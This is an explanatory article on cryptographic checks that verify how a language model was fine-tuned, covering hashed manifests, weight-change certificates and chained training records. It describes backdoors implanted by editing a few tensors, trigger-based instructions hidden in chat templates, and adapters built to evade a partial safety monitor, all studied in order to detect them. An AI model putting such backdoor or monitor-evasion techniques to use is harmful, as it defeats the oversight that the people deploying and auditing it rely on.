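# Cryptographic checks for altered base models and exceeded training limits: which attacks they cover

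## What the verifier is given and what it must decide

Cryptographic checks on model training let one party confirm how another trained an AI model, when the other may have reason to lie. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training data well. Few organisations train a model from scratch. Most take a base model, whose weights another developer has already published, and train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Two fine-tuned models can look alike from the outside even if one started from altered weights or went through ten times more training than its maker admits.

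The trainer trains the model and produces evidence about it. The verifier, which may be a person or a program, examines that evidence and accepts or rejects it. The trainer may be dishonest and may know exactly how the verifier works.

### Who would want such a check

In the most ordinary case, a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that the company may skip part of the customer's data or use different settings, while the customer sees only the result. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider a harder case, where the customer never receives the weights and can only query the finished model. They worry that a provider could do less work than promised, and also that it could bias the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

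*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) names platform operators, auditors and regulators as possible verifiers. A platform that hosts modified models did not order the training, but it has good reason not to distribute a model whose safety training somebody has secretly removed. The paper assumes that the trainer can change the weights in any way, including by editing them directly without training.

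Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, can take on the duties of a model provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold: the duties begin when the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into the original model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them and set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would impose fines.

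Governments might want the same assurance from each other. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines a hypothetical US-China agreement that would forbid any training run above a set amount of computation unless the country running it declares it in advance and accepts monitoring. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could let the two countries agree on more, because each would be more confident that the other keeps its word.

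### A worked example

Suppose a developer has published a base model with 8 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight). A trainer undertakes to fine-tune it for at most 1,000 update steps. In each step the model processes a batch of 64 sequences of text, each 2,048 tokens long, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and the training program then adjusts the weights once. The full run covers

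1,000 × 64 × 2,048 = 131,072,000 tokens.

The trainer uses low-rank adaptation, a method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced, which freezes the model's 8 billion original weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. To each matrix W, the method adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, multiplied by a fixed scaling factor γ, so the model computes with W + γBA. The rank is the inner dimension of the product BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 together hold 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. The example uses rank 16 on every layer.

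Frozen weights also make training cheaper. The usual estimate, which the Commission's guidelines adopt for large language models of the standard design, is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from three multiplications and three additions per parameter per token. The model performs one such pair to compute its output. Training then needs a second pair to carry the error signal back to the layer before, and a third to work out how the weight itself should change. A frozen weight never changes, so the third pair drops out and four operations remain. The second pair cannot go as well, because the adapters in earlier layers still need the error signal. The AI company Thinking Machines counts the same way in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* and concludes that the method needs slightly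 more than two thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning. For the example this gives

4 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.31 × 10⁸) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

against 6.3 × 10¹⁸ if every weight were trainable. The adapter's own cost hardly matters. Thinking Machines report 0.70 billion parameters for a rank-256 adapter on all layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapter size grows in proportion to rank, so rank 16 comes to about 44 million parameters, which add less than one per cent to the total. (The estimate leaves out part of the attention computation, which grows in importance with much longer texts.)

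The whole run would take about two hours and twenty minutes on a single H100, a common data-centre chip, assuming it runs at half the peak speed listed in the Commission's guidelines. A second run of the same size, kept out of the record, would take the trainer another afternoon. When a trainer cannot know or estimate the base model's training computation, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models without systemic risk. The example uses roughly 8,000 times less than that, so a regulator enforcing the one-third rule here would have little concern about the declared run and would care mainly about undeclared training.

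### The evidence and the cryptography behind it

The trainer usually gives the verifier short values that stand for the training files, along with some means of checking claims about them. These files include the starting weights, the data in the order of use, the settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. The trainer could in principle hand over the files themselves so that the verifier could repeat the run, but this is usually impractical because they are huge and much of their content is confidential.

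A hash is the simplest of these. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits. The same file always yields the same hash, and finding two different files with the same hash is computationally infeasible. The 8 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, but their 256-bit hash takes up only 32 bytes.

A Merkle tree reduces many pieces of data to a single hash, the root, by hashing each piece and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. Someone who knows only the root can later confirm that a given piece belongs to the collection if they receive a few neighbouring hashes. In the example, this takes 16 hashes for any one of the 64,000 sequences.

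A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), it must be hiding, so that the value leaks nothing about the data, and binding, so that nobody can later open it to different data. A plain hash is binding but may not be hiding, since anyone who guesses the file can test the guess, so commitment schemes mix in a random number.

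A commitment stops a trainer from showing one model to an auditor and serving another to customers, but only if someone also checks the served model against it.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true.

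A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The trainer first expresses the computation as a large system of equations, then proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. Xia and colleagues put the time for checking such a proof at milliseconds to seconds. But generating the proof for a single fine-tuning step with an adapter takes about a thousand times longer than the step itself.

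Completeness and soundness describe how far a verifier can rely on a proof system. Completeness means that the verifier accepts whenever the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol. Soundness means that a trainer can get a false statement accepted only with a stated, very small probability, normally assuming the trainer cannot break the underlying cryptography. Both properties apply only to the statement as written. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs show that an update has the permitted structure, but that a model that passes may still behave badly.

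A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that protects the program and data inside it, even from the machine's own operating system. In remote attestation, the chip signs a measurement of that program so that a distant verifier can confirm which code produced a result. The verifier must trust the chip's manufacturer, and Jin and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the hardware. These environments have too little memory for a whole large model, so Jin and colleagues' design recomputes one portion of the training at a time.

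Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, aim to prove that a released model came from a public starting point under a declared training program and with committed data. In the example, the verifier must decide whether the run began from the published 8 billion weights, whether the recorded steps lead to the adapter that the trainer released, and whether the run stayed within its limit. The verifier needs one input from outside the evidence, the correct hash or commitment for the base model. A separate, trusted developer publishes it in Shang and colleagues' setting, but in Jin and colleagues' setting the cloud provider does. The provider is also the suspected party, so the customer has to take that starting point on trust.

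### Four meanings of "training limit"

A limit on training can apply to the number of update steps, the amount of data, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic operations counted above), or the size of the change to the weights. These are easy to confuse because they rise together in an ordinary training run, but a trainer who wants to exceed one limit can change the run so that they don't. The table compares the declared run with some variations on it.

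| Run | Update steps | Distinct tokens | Operations | Change to each weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run | 1,000 | 131 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | rank 16 at most |
| Batches ten times larger | 1,000 | 1.31 billion | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | rank 16 at most |
| Ten passes over the same text | 10,000 | 131 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | rank 16 at most |
| One sequence per step | 64,000 | 131 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | rank 16 at most |
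| All weights trainable, less text | 667 | 87 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | any rank |
| Weights edited directly | 0 | 0 | close to 0 | any rank |

The run with larger batches stays within the step limit but uses ten times the data and computation. Repeated passes over the same text are also common in honest practice. One model in the Commission's annex went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. A limit on dataset size would have counted only the 61 billion. The only dependable link between the columns is that, with the model and training method fixed, a cap on operations also caps the number of tokens. A step limit gives the same protection only if the verifier also checks the batch size and sequence length.

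Limits on weight change are also ambiguous. Shang and colleagues distinguish the overall magnitude of the change (the square root of the sum of squared differences), its rank, and the number of weights that differ. A rank-16 adapter satisfies a rank limit of 16 however large its values are. A tiny change to every weight can satisfy a magnitude limit but break the limits on rank and on the number of changed weights.

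For a limit on operations, the parties also have to agree on what counts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement mechanisms for international agreements, notes that a threshold can refer to total operations or to operations per second, and that a cap on speed does not stop a slow run from going on for longer. The European Commission counts all operations equally whatever their numerical precision, but excludes those that recompute intermediate results to save memory. For models with systemic risk, it includes the operations used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It accepts estimates within a margin of 30 per cent. That may be good enough for deciding who has to file documents, but a cryptographic check needs an exact number to compare, which is easier to get by counting steps or tokens than by counting operations.

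### Attack classes, attack vectors and the forms of a check

An attack class contains all attacks that break the same requirement. An attack vector is a specific method of attack that somebody has tried in a test. In the example, one requirement is that the run starts from the published weights, and any alteration of those 8 billion numbers belongs to the class that breaks it. Vectors in that class include replacing the base model with a different one, changing a single layer, and giving the base model a round of private training before the declared run begins. The requirement that the run has at most 1,000 steps defines a separate class, with vectors such as a record that openly contains 1,200 steps, or one that omits 200 of those steps.

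A requirement can cover more attacks than anyone could list, whereas a test covers the vectors its designers thought of. The form of a check largely determines whether it rejects a whole class of attacks or only some of the vectors in that class.

In an exact comparison, the verifier computes a value and checks whether it equals the expected one. If the hash of the weights at the start of the run differs from the published hash, the verifier rejects, regardless of which weights the trainer altered or why. The comparison covers only the file that the verifier hashed.

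A proof of a stated relation covers claims that an equality check cannot, such as that the final weights differ from the base only by a permitted amount, or that each recorded step follows correctly from the one before. The verifier can reject every violation of the relation, up to the soundness error, without seeing the weights. The proof cannot detect training that the relation does not cover.

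With sampling, the verifier examines only part of the evidence, chosen at random after the trainer has committed to all of it. The verifier usually does this by replay, which means re-running selected training steps. Jin and colleagues combine replay with an exact comparison of hashes, which confirms that the stored data match the commitments. A trusted execution environment then recomputes the selected blocks and accepts small numerical differences, because hardware does not reproduce floating-point arithmetic exactly. The chance of catching a false step depends on how many steps the trainer falsified, how many the verifier re-runs, and whether the falsification is larger than the tolerated difference.

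## Checks on the base weights: exact identity and permitted change

Low-rank adaptation freezes the published weights, so in the worked example all 8 billion should be the same before and after the run. The verifier can test this by comparing hashes. If the agreement allows the trainer to change these weights, the hashes will differ even for an honest trainer, and the verifier instead needs a proof that the change stayed within a limit.

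### Comparing the weights with a signed manifest

A model file stores its weights as tensors, which are arrays of numbers, each usually holding one weight matrix. The publisher and the verifier have to agree on a file format before hashing, because a hash depends on bytes and the same weights can be stored as different bytes. Reordering the tensors or converting 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones changes the hash, even though every weight keeps its value.

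The publisher then hashes each tensor along with its name, shape and number type. Including the name prevents a trainer from swapping two matrices of the same size between layers. The shape matters because the same bytes could describe a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix or a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest, combines them into a single value, for example with a Merkle tree, and signs that value. If the example model has 300 tensors, the list of hashes takes less than 10 kilobytes.

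The verifier checks the signature with the publisher's public key and recomputes every hash from the trainer's copy. It rejects the copy if any hash differs or if any tensor is missing or extra. The combined value alone would be enough to detect a change, but the separate hashes also show which tensors changed.

This check covers every change to the hashed bytes, including accidental ones such as disk errors. With a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256, a trainer would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files to find a different one with the published hash, and nobody knows a usable shortcut. A dishonest publisher could more easily prepare two files with the same hash before publishing, but that still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The verifier needs no numerical tolerance because it compares stored bytes and does not recompute any training.

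The list of hashes (the manifest) is signed because someone who can replace a model file on a download site can probably also replace the list next to it. For the same reason, the verifier should get the public key from somewhere else. The verifier also has to know which revision of the model the trainer promised to use. Otherwise the trainer could present an older version with its manifest, and the signature would still be valid.

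### A test against a real backdoor

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, tested a verifier of this kind against a backdoor they had implanted themselves. Their target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, released in August 2026. The model includes a table of 51 billion numbers, from which it retrieves values that depend on the input text. They left the table unchanged and retrained only six small tensors that control how the retrieved values enter the computation. Those six hold 32.8 million numbers, or 0.019 per cent of the model.

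When a prompt contained the trigger phrase, the altered model complied with 47.8 per cent of the harmful requests in one standard collection, against 0.9 per cent without the phrase. In a second altered copy, trained for another collection, compliance rose from 0 to 64 per cent. That copy answered 84 per cent of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 per cent for the original, so someone testing it without knowing the trigger would have noticed very little.

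The verifier accepted the original model, rejected the altered one, and flagged exactly the six tensors that had changed. A separate comparison, which hashed the raw bytes of every tensor and all the descriptive fields in the file, found the same six differences and no others. Fogel and colleagues note that a verifier that hashed only the big table would have accepted the backdoored model, because the attack did not change that table.

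The number of attacks tested matters less for an exact comparison than for most kinds of check, where one attack on one model would be weak evidence. The test adds some confidence that the software reads all the files and can handle a full-size model.

Fogel and colleagues list what their verifier misses. It accepts a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, gives no protection if an attacker controls the signing key or the system that builds the files, and cannot detect changes made in the running model's memory after the check. In the worked example, a matching hash shows that the trainer's copy matches the published base model, but the verifier still has to trust the publisher and establish that training started from that copy.

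### What the manifest has to list

A model's output depends on more than its weights, so the manifest should also cover the computation graph (the sequence of operations the model performs), the tokenizer, the configuration and any adapter. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) makes the same recommendation for the graph, because a change there can leave every weight intact.

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a manifest leaves something out. They compared declared and observed hashes for the parts of a deployed system, including the model with its tokenizer, the instructions that precede every conversation, and the system's software dependencies. The comparison rejected all six kinds of tampering in their main test. This was inevitable because each kind altered a part that the manifest listed.

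They then altered two things it did not list. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, changed a third of the outputs. Inserting an instruction through the chat template, the pattern that wraps each message before the model processes it, changed 77.5 per cent. Both alterations passed the hash check. They also tested an inserted instruction that took effect only on a trigger. This version passed the hash check too, and it made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary task, but 86.2 per cent of its answers to 58 triggered prompts were harmful.

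Hashing more files also causes more false rejections. When Su and colleagues reworded the opening instructions or installed a minor software update, the comparison failed every time, even though no decision changed. An honest trainer who needs such an update must first get a new signed manifest.

### Why a watermark is a weaker check

Some systems identify a model by a watermark instead of a hash. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for makers of phones and similar devices who want only their own models to run on the hardware. The maker hides a short pattern of bits, 20 per layer on average, by slightly adjusting the weights. To read the pattern, a program in the device's trusted execution environment feeds secret inputs to a layer and multiplies the output by a secret matrix. The layer passes if every bit is correct.

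Zhang and colleagues tested this on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They altered four randomly chosen layers by further training. All four failed, but the other 28 layers, or 87.5 per cent, still passed. How soon a device catches the change therefore depends on which layers it examines. It picks four at random in each round and runs one round for every 100 tokens that the model generates. If t of n layers have changed and the device examines k per round, the chance that it misses them all in r rounds is

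(C(n − t, k) / C(n, k))ʳ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of n. For four altered layers this comes to 57 per cent after one round and about 0.35 per cent after ten. For a single altered layer it is 87.5 per cent after one round and still 26 per cent after ten. A hash of the whole file would reject in both cases at the first attempt.

These figures are based on the assumption that an altered layer always fails, but another of the experiments suggests otherwise. Zhang and colleagues watermarked a smaller model with 16 layers and then quantised it, rounding its weights to 4 bits. Rounding changes nearly all the weights, but 14 of the 16 layers still carried an intact watermark. A second stage of watermarking after quantisation restored it in all 16. A manufacturer may well want a watermark that survives this kind of processing, but a verifier who has to know that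 nobody changed the weights needs a check that fails after even the slightest change. The device also monitors the memory that holds the model and blocks execution if its contents change, but the system software provides that protection, not the watermark.

### When the weights may change

If the trainer releases the adapter as a separate file, the verifier can check the base weights by hashing them and read the adapter's maximum rank from the shape of its matrices. If the trainer instead adds the adapter into the base weights and releases only the sum, or trains all the weights directly, the hashes differ and the verifier learns only that something changed. If the trainer also keeps the new weights secret, the verifier cannot subtract the old weights from them to measure the change.

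The certificates of Shang and colleagues are for this situation. The developer of the base model publishes a commitment C₀ to its weights W₀, and the trainer publishes a commitment C* to the new weights W*. The verifier writes a policy F, the set of changes it will permit. The trainer then proves in zero knowledge that it knows weights and random numbers r₀ and r* for which

C₀ = Com(W₀; r₀), C* = Com(W*; r*) and W* − W₀ ∈ F.

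The first two conditions tie the proof to the published commitments, so the trainer cannot substitute a different pair of models that complies. The last one, the compliance condition, concerns only the difference between the two sets of weights, so a compliant change could result from one training step, a million steps or none.

The policy can set a separate limit for each weight matrix. Shang and colleagues give a certificate for each of their three kinds of limit. Below, Δ is the change to one matrix.

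The norm check requires that the overall size of the change, ‖Δ‖, not exceed a limit ε. The trainer multiplies every entry of Δ by a random sign, plus or minus, and adds the results to get a sum z. The square of z equals ‖Δ‖² on average, so a large change tends to produce large sums. The trainer does this for 40 sets of signs, commits to the 40 sums, and proves that each follows from the committed weights and lies below a threshold τ. The signs come from a hash of the weight commitments. If the trainer knew the signs before committing to the weights, it could pick a change whose signed entries cancel out.

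**Rank.** To show that Δ has rank at most r, the trainer treats it as a polynomial in two variables, with the entry in row i and column j as the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. If the rank is at most r, this polynomial is a sum of r products fₖ(X)gₖ(Y). The trainer commits to these factors, then the verifier picks a random point (x, y) and checks that the polynomial and the sum have the same value there. If the rank is higher, no choice of factors makes the two equal everywhere, but they can still agree at some points. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the chance of picking such a point is at most 8,190/q, where q is the size of the number system used for the proof. This is below 2⁻²⁴³ when q is at least 2²⁵⁶.

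A **sparsity** limit allows at most k weights to change. The trainer commits to the claimed changes and to a list that marks each weight as changed or unchanged. It proves that the list marks at most k weights as changed and that the claimed change is zero for every other weight. Then it multiplies each real change by a random number, adds the results, and proves that the claimed changes give the same total with the same random numbers. If any weight marked unchanged has in fact changed, the totals agree with probability 1/q.

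Shang and colleagues ran all three on single matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and tried one kind of violation against each, 500 times.

| Limit | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to prove | Violation | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm at most ε | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s | norm of 1.5ε | 498 of 500 |
| Rank at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s | rank 16 | 500 of 500 |
| At most 100 changed weights | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s | 500 changed weights | 500 of 500 |

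None of the certificates rejected a permitted change in 500 honest trials each. The proofs also take much less time than a general-purpose proof system, which would need about 11 hours to prove the norm limit for one such matrix. For all of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, proving took 6.2 minutes on one processor core and the proof was 1.7 megabytes. Proving time grows with the number of weights. At the speed in the table, a rank certificate for all 8 billion weights in the worked example would take just under four hours, although separate matrices can be proved in parallel.

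All these times come from a prototype that simulates part of the cryptography, so they are a better guide to how running time grows than to how long a finished product would take.

### Problems with the norm and rank limits

The rejection rate for the norm certificate is hard to square with its published threshold, which is

τ = ε × √(2 ln(2m/δ)),

where m is the number of sums and δ the permitted error. With m = 40 and δ = 0.005 this gives 4.4ε. The value is so high because an honest trainer right at the limit should pass all 40 comparisons with a probability of at least 99.5 per cent, and the formula does guarantee that. But soundness needs a guarantee in the other direction, that an excessive change will push at least one sum over the threshold. The theorem claims this for any change larger than 1.35ε. Its proof relies on a lemma that limits how often the sums are large, and uses it as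 though it limited how often they are small.

For example, if the trainer changes a single entry by 4ε, each of the 40 sums is either 4ε or −4ε. All of them stay below the threshold, so the verifier always accepts this change, even though it is four times the permitted size.

The check does little better against a change spread evenly over the matrix. At a norm of 1.5ε, which Shang and colleagues tested, each sum roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5ε and exceeds 4.4ε about once in 300 tries. At least one of the 40 sums would exceed that threshold in about 13 per cent of trials, not the 99.6 per cent that they report. The reported figure cannot be right unless the experiment used a tighter threshold than the published one. An evenly spread change would have to reach about 2.9ε before the check rejected it 99.5 per cent of the time. Comparing the average of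 the squared sums with a threshold, instead of each sum separately, would give a much tighter limit. A verifier who sets ε should not count on the published check to enforce a limit stricter than 4.4ε.

The argument for the rank certificate is stronger, but it concerns exact rank, and real weights are rounded. Suppose an honest trainer adds a rank-16 adapter to the base weights and saves the sum in a 16-bit format. Rounding shifts each entry slightly and independently, so the difference between the saved weights and the base weights will usually have full rank, and an exact check would reject it. The trainer can avoid this by keeping the adapter separate or by choosing values for which the sum needs no rounding.

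A related soundness problem arises because the proof uses arithmetic that wraps around at a very large prime, like the hours on a clock, so two different matrices can have the same representation. Dahlem and Vieira (2026) warn in *ServeGuard* that a rank check in such arithmetic is unsound on its own. Rejecting any number too large for the agreed format before it can wrap around fixes this. Shang and colleagues include a proof that the sums in the norm certificate stay within range, but their description of the rank certificate includes no such proof for the weights.

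### A permitted change can still be harmful

Even a flawless certificate would not show how the model behaves, so Shang and colleagues recommend testing its behaviour separately. They also note that if a model's output never changes by more than L times the change in its weights, a norm limit of ε caps the change in output at L × ε. They concede that this bound can be very loose, and it doesn't show whether the change is for the worse.

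Fogel and colleagues needed to change only 0.019 per cent of the weights to implant their backdoor. A sparsity limit that let a trainer change up to 0.1 per cent of the weights, anywhere in the model, would have allowed it.

Dahlem and Vieira compared limits on norm, rank and sparsity with their own system, ServeGuard. They calibrated the limits so that an honest adapter would pass, then built a second adapter with the same norm and rank but a hidden payload. The second adapter passed all the limits, but ServeGuard rejected it.

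### ServeGuard's narrower certificate

ServeGuard is for models that run alongside a safety monitor that examines their internal state. Such a monitor often responds to only part of that state. In a transformer language model, each attention layer has query and key matrices, which determine which tokens influence which others, and a value matrix, which determines what information passes between them. A monitor that examines only the queries and keys of one attention unit in GPT-2 responds to 128 of the internal state's 768 dimensions. An adapter on the value matrix can pick up signals in the other 640 without changing what the monitor reports.

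Looking for suspicious activity in those unmonitored dimensions does not help, because an honest adapter can also use them heavily. Dahlem and Vieira trained an honest adapter on GPT-2 and found 88 per cent of its weight (measured by norm) there, compared with 91 per cent for a random adapter. They therefore require the publisher of an adapter to build it so that it cannot use those dimensions at all.

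The method is simple linear algebra. Let M be the matrix that turns the internal state x into what the monitor receives. An adapter adds BAx to the output of the value matrix. The publisher must construct A as a product CM, so that

BAx = BCMx.

If Mx is zero, the monitor receives nothing and the adapter contributes nothing, whatever B contains. The publisher commits to A and C and proves in zero knowledge that A − CM = 0. The verifier computes M from the public base model, so the publisher cannot substitute a more convenient matrix. In the version that Dahlem and Vieira measured, the proof tests the equation with ten random vectors, and a false equation passes with probability about 2⁻¹³⁰, provided the cryptography and the proof software are sound. For the 12 value adapters of GPT-2, the proofs took 555 seconds to produce and 4.1 seconds to verify.

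On a model with half a billion parameters, adapters restricted to a quarter of the dimensions kept 98 to 99 per cent of the benefit of an unrestricted adapter, and the choice of quarter made little difference. That choice mattered a great deal for security, because the certificate covers only what the adapter adds, and the base model's own value matrix may also respond to unmonitored dimensions. With a monitor that Dahlem and Vieira fitted to the value matrix, none of that response remained. With a monitor based on queries and keys plus some extra dimensions, 43 per cent remained, and with a random monitor, 89 per cent remained.

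Dahlem and Vieira set out the limits of their certificate. The base model has to be public. The certificate covers only the value matrices, one layer at a time, and how much it protects depends on the chosen monitor. A separate check compares the adapter with the commitment when an operator loads it, but cannot show that the processor then runs the same numbers. The certificate also does not stop an adapter from doing harm in the dimensions the monitor covers. To demonstrate this, they built an adapter that passed every check but affected the model's output seven times more strongly on a trigger prompt than on others. The monitor would have received the signal, but somebody would still have had to recognise it as a problem.

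### One changed entry

If 0.001 is added to one of the 16.8 million entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, changing it from 0.02 to 0.021, the hash changes too. This is because neighbouring numbers around 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for weights, so the edit changes the stored bytes. If the entry had been 1, the sum would have rounded back to 1, leaving no change to detect. The table compares the checks on this edit, with limits from the worked example and from Shang and colleagues' tests.

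| Check | What the verifier compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the tensor | new hash against the published one | rejects |
| Norm limit of 3.0 | 0.001 against 3.0 | accepts |
| Rank limit of 16 | rank 1 against 16 | accepts |
| Sparsity limit of 100 | 1 changed weight against 100 | accepts |

The edit passes the three limits because it is a permitted change, and more sophisticated proofs would not alter that. If the matrix were a value matrix, ServeGuard would almost certainly reject the edit, because the changed entry responds to a single coordinate of the internal state, and a monitor that covers only part of the state is unlikely to capture exactly that coordinate. ServeGuard would therefore reject an edit that probably has no noticeable effect, although it accepted the adapter with the trigger.

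An edit of 0.001 is harmless, but the limits allow much larger ones. A norm limit of 3.0 would let the same entry rise from 0.02 to 3.02. The published threshold would let it rise by 13 before the verifier rejected the change, and a policy with only a rank limit would let it rise by any amount.

The attacks a verifier can reject therefore depend on what the policy allows for each tensor, and a policy can easily permit more than the training needs. For GPT-2, Shang and colleagues allowed rank-8 changes in the 48 attention matrices, which had adapters, and changes with a norm of up to 3.0 in the feedforward matrices, which did not. Training only the adapters would have left the feedforward matrices unchanged, but the layers without adapters had moved by between 0.3 and 2.9, and the verifier accepted them. A policy that required matching hashes for every tensor without an adapter would have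 rejected the model.

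## Checks on the number and content of training steps

To enforce the 1,000-step limit in the worked example, the verifier needs evidence about the training steps, because neither a hash comparison nor a certificate for a permitted change depends on how many steps the trainer took.

### A chained record

A training step takes the current state of the run and a batch of text, and produces the next state. The training program first computes the gradient, which measures for each trainable number how fast the model's error would rise if that number increased. An optimizer then uses the gradient to change the numbers. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each trainable number: m, the average of the gradient, and v, the average of its square. If θ stands for the trainable numbers and g for the gradient, step t computes

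mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ,

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²,

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ × m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − ηₜλθₜ₋₁.

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the step size and usually follows a schedule, while β₁, β₂, ε and λ are constants. The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, and the correction depends on the step number.

The state of a training run includes more than the model's weights. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) also include the optimizer's averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the dataset. They warn that omitting any of these can change the course of training even when the saved weights look plausible.

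A chain of hashes can fix all of it. Let H be the hash function and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data. Write o for everything in the state apart from the trainable numbers, b for the batch, and σ for the agreed settings, which include the hash of the base model. Then

r₀ = H(σ ‖ 0 ‖ H(θ₀) ‖ H(o₀)),

rₜ = H(rₜ₋₁ ‖ t ‖ H(θₜ) ‖ H(oₜ) ‖ H(bₜ)).

Each record contains the hash of the one before, so changing batch 400 would change record 400 and every later record. Once the trainer has published r₁₀₀₀, it can no longer alter, drop or reorder an earlier step without the verifier noticing.

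Keeping such a record takes little storage or time. The adapter in the example has about 44 million numbers, and AdamW keeps two more for each. At four bytes per number, one complete state takes about 530 megabytes and all 1,000 states would take 530 gigabytes, but the records total less than 140 kilobytes. On models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues found that hashing the state slowed each step by at most 0.74 per cent, and that publishing commitments and saving occasional checkpoints in the background added at most another 0.20 per cent.

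A chain of hashes does not show that any training happened, because a trainer could invent all 1,000 states and hash them correctly. The verifier must also check that applying the update equations to each state and the next batch gives the next state. It can require a zero-knowledge proof for every step or replay a random sample of steps.

### The start, the end and the count

Even if every step in the chain is correct, the verifier still needs to confirm that the first state is the published one, the last state is the released model, and the final step number is no higher than 1,000.

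If nobody checks the adapter's starting weights, the trainer can run 5,000 steps in private and then begin the record with the resulting adapter. All 1,000 recorded steps are genuine, but the released model was trained for 6,000. Checking the base model's hash does not reveal the extra steps, because they changed only the adapter.

To rule out an adapter that has already been trained, the verifier has to know what an untrained one looks like. In standard low-rank adaptation, the matrix B starts at zero, so the product BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The matrix A starts with random numbers. The verifier should check that B is zero and that A matches the values generated from a seed the trainer did not choose. If it checked only B, the trainer could reuse an A from an earlier run and start with some of the benefit of that training.

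The optimizer's averages should also start at zero. AdamW carries most of the previous average into the new one, so a trainer who could freely choose the initial average m₀ could move the weights almost anywhere in the first step, regardless of the batch, and still satisfy all three equations.

Unless the verifier checks which model is released, the trainer can prove an honest run of 1,000 steps and then release a different model, such as the same one trained for another 5,000 steps. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover the released model. The verifier prevents this by hashing the released adapter and comparing the result with H(θ₁₀₀₀).

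If nobody checks the step count, a trainer can exceed the limit by submitting a chain of, say, 6,000 correct steps with the right start and end. The verifier would notice this in a list of individual step records, but it may receive only one combined proof, whose size hardly depends on the number of steps. The public statement therefore has to include the final step number. Each step's proof must also show that the number rises by exactly one, or the trainer could use the same number several times.

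The parties also have to define a step. Xia and colleagues' test run processed sequences in groups of eight and updated the weights after every four groups, so each update used 32 sequences. Each step's proof therefore has to fix the number and length of the sequences per update.

The final record in Xia and colleagues' design includes the number of steps, the commitment to the base weights and a hash of the final weights. They tested leaving out individual parts of the step record on a tiny two-layer model. Without the settings hash, a different base model passed. Without the batch hash, data from outside the committed dataset passed, and without the checkpoint hash, a forged checkpoint passed in the last part of the run.

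### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a system designed by Akgül and colleagues, proves every training step in zero knowledge and then merges the proofs. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the starting model, a commitment to the dataset and a hash of a manifest. The manifest lists the rules of the run: data sources and licences, how to draw batches, the placement and rank of the adapters, the optimizer's constants, the learning-rate schedule and the permitted numerical error. A notary, such as a public registry, can record all three values so that the trainer cannot replace them later.

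A sampler then picks the batches. In public mode, a seed and the step number determine the examples in each batch, so the verifier can derive the same list and use Merkle paths to check that every example belongs to the committed dataset. In private mode, the trainer keeps its choice of examples secret and proves in zero knowledge that they belong to the dataset, which makes proving 6.4 per cent slower. The trainer can also prove that it respected quotas, for example that medical texts made up at most 5 per cent of an epoch (normally one pass over the data).

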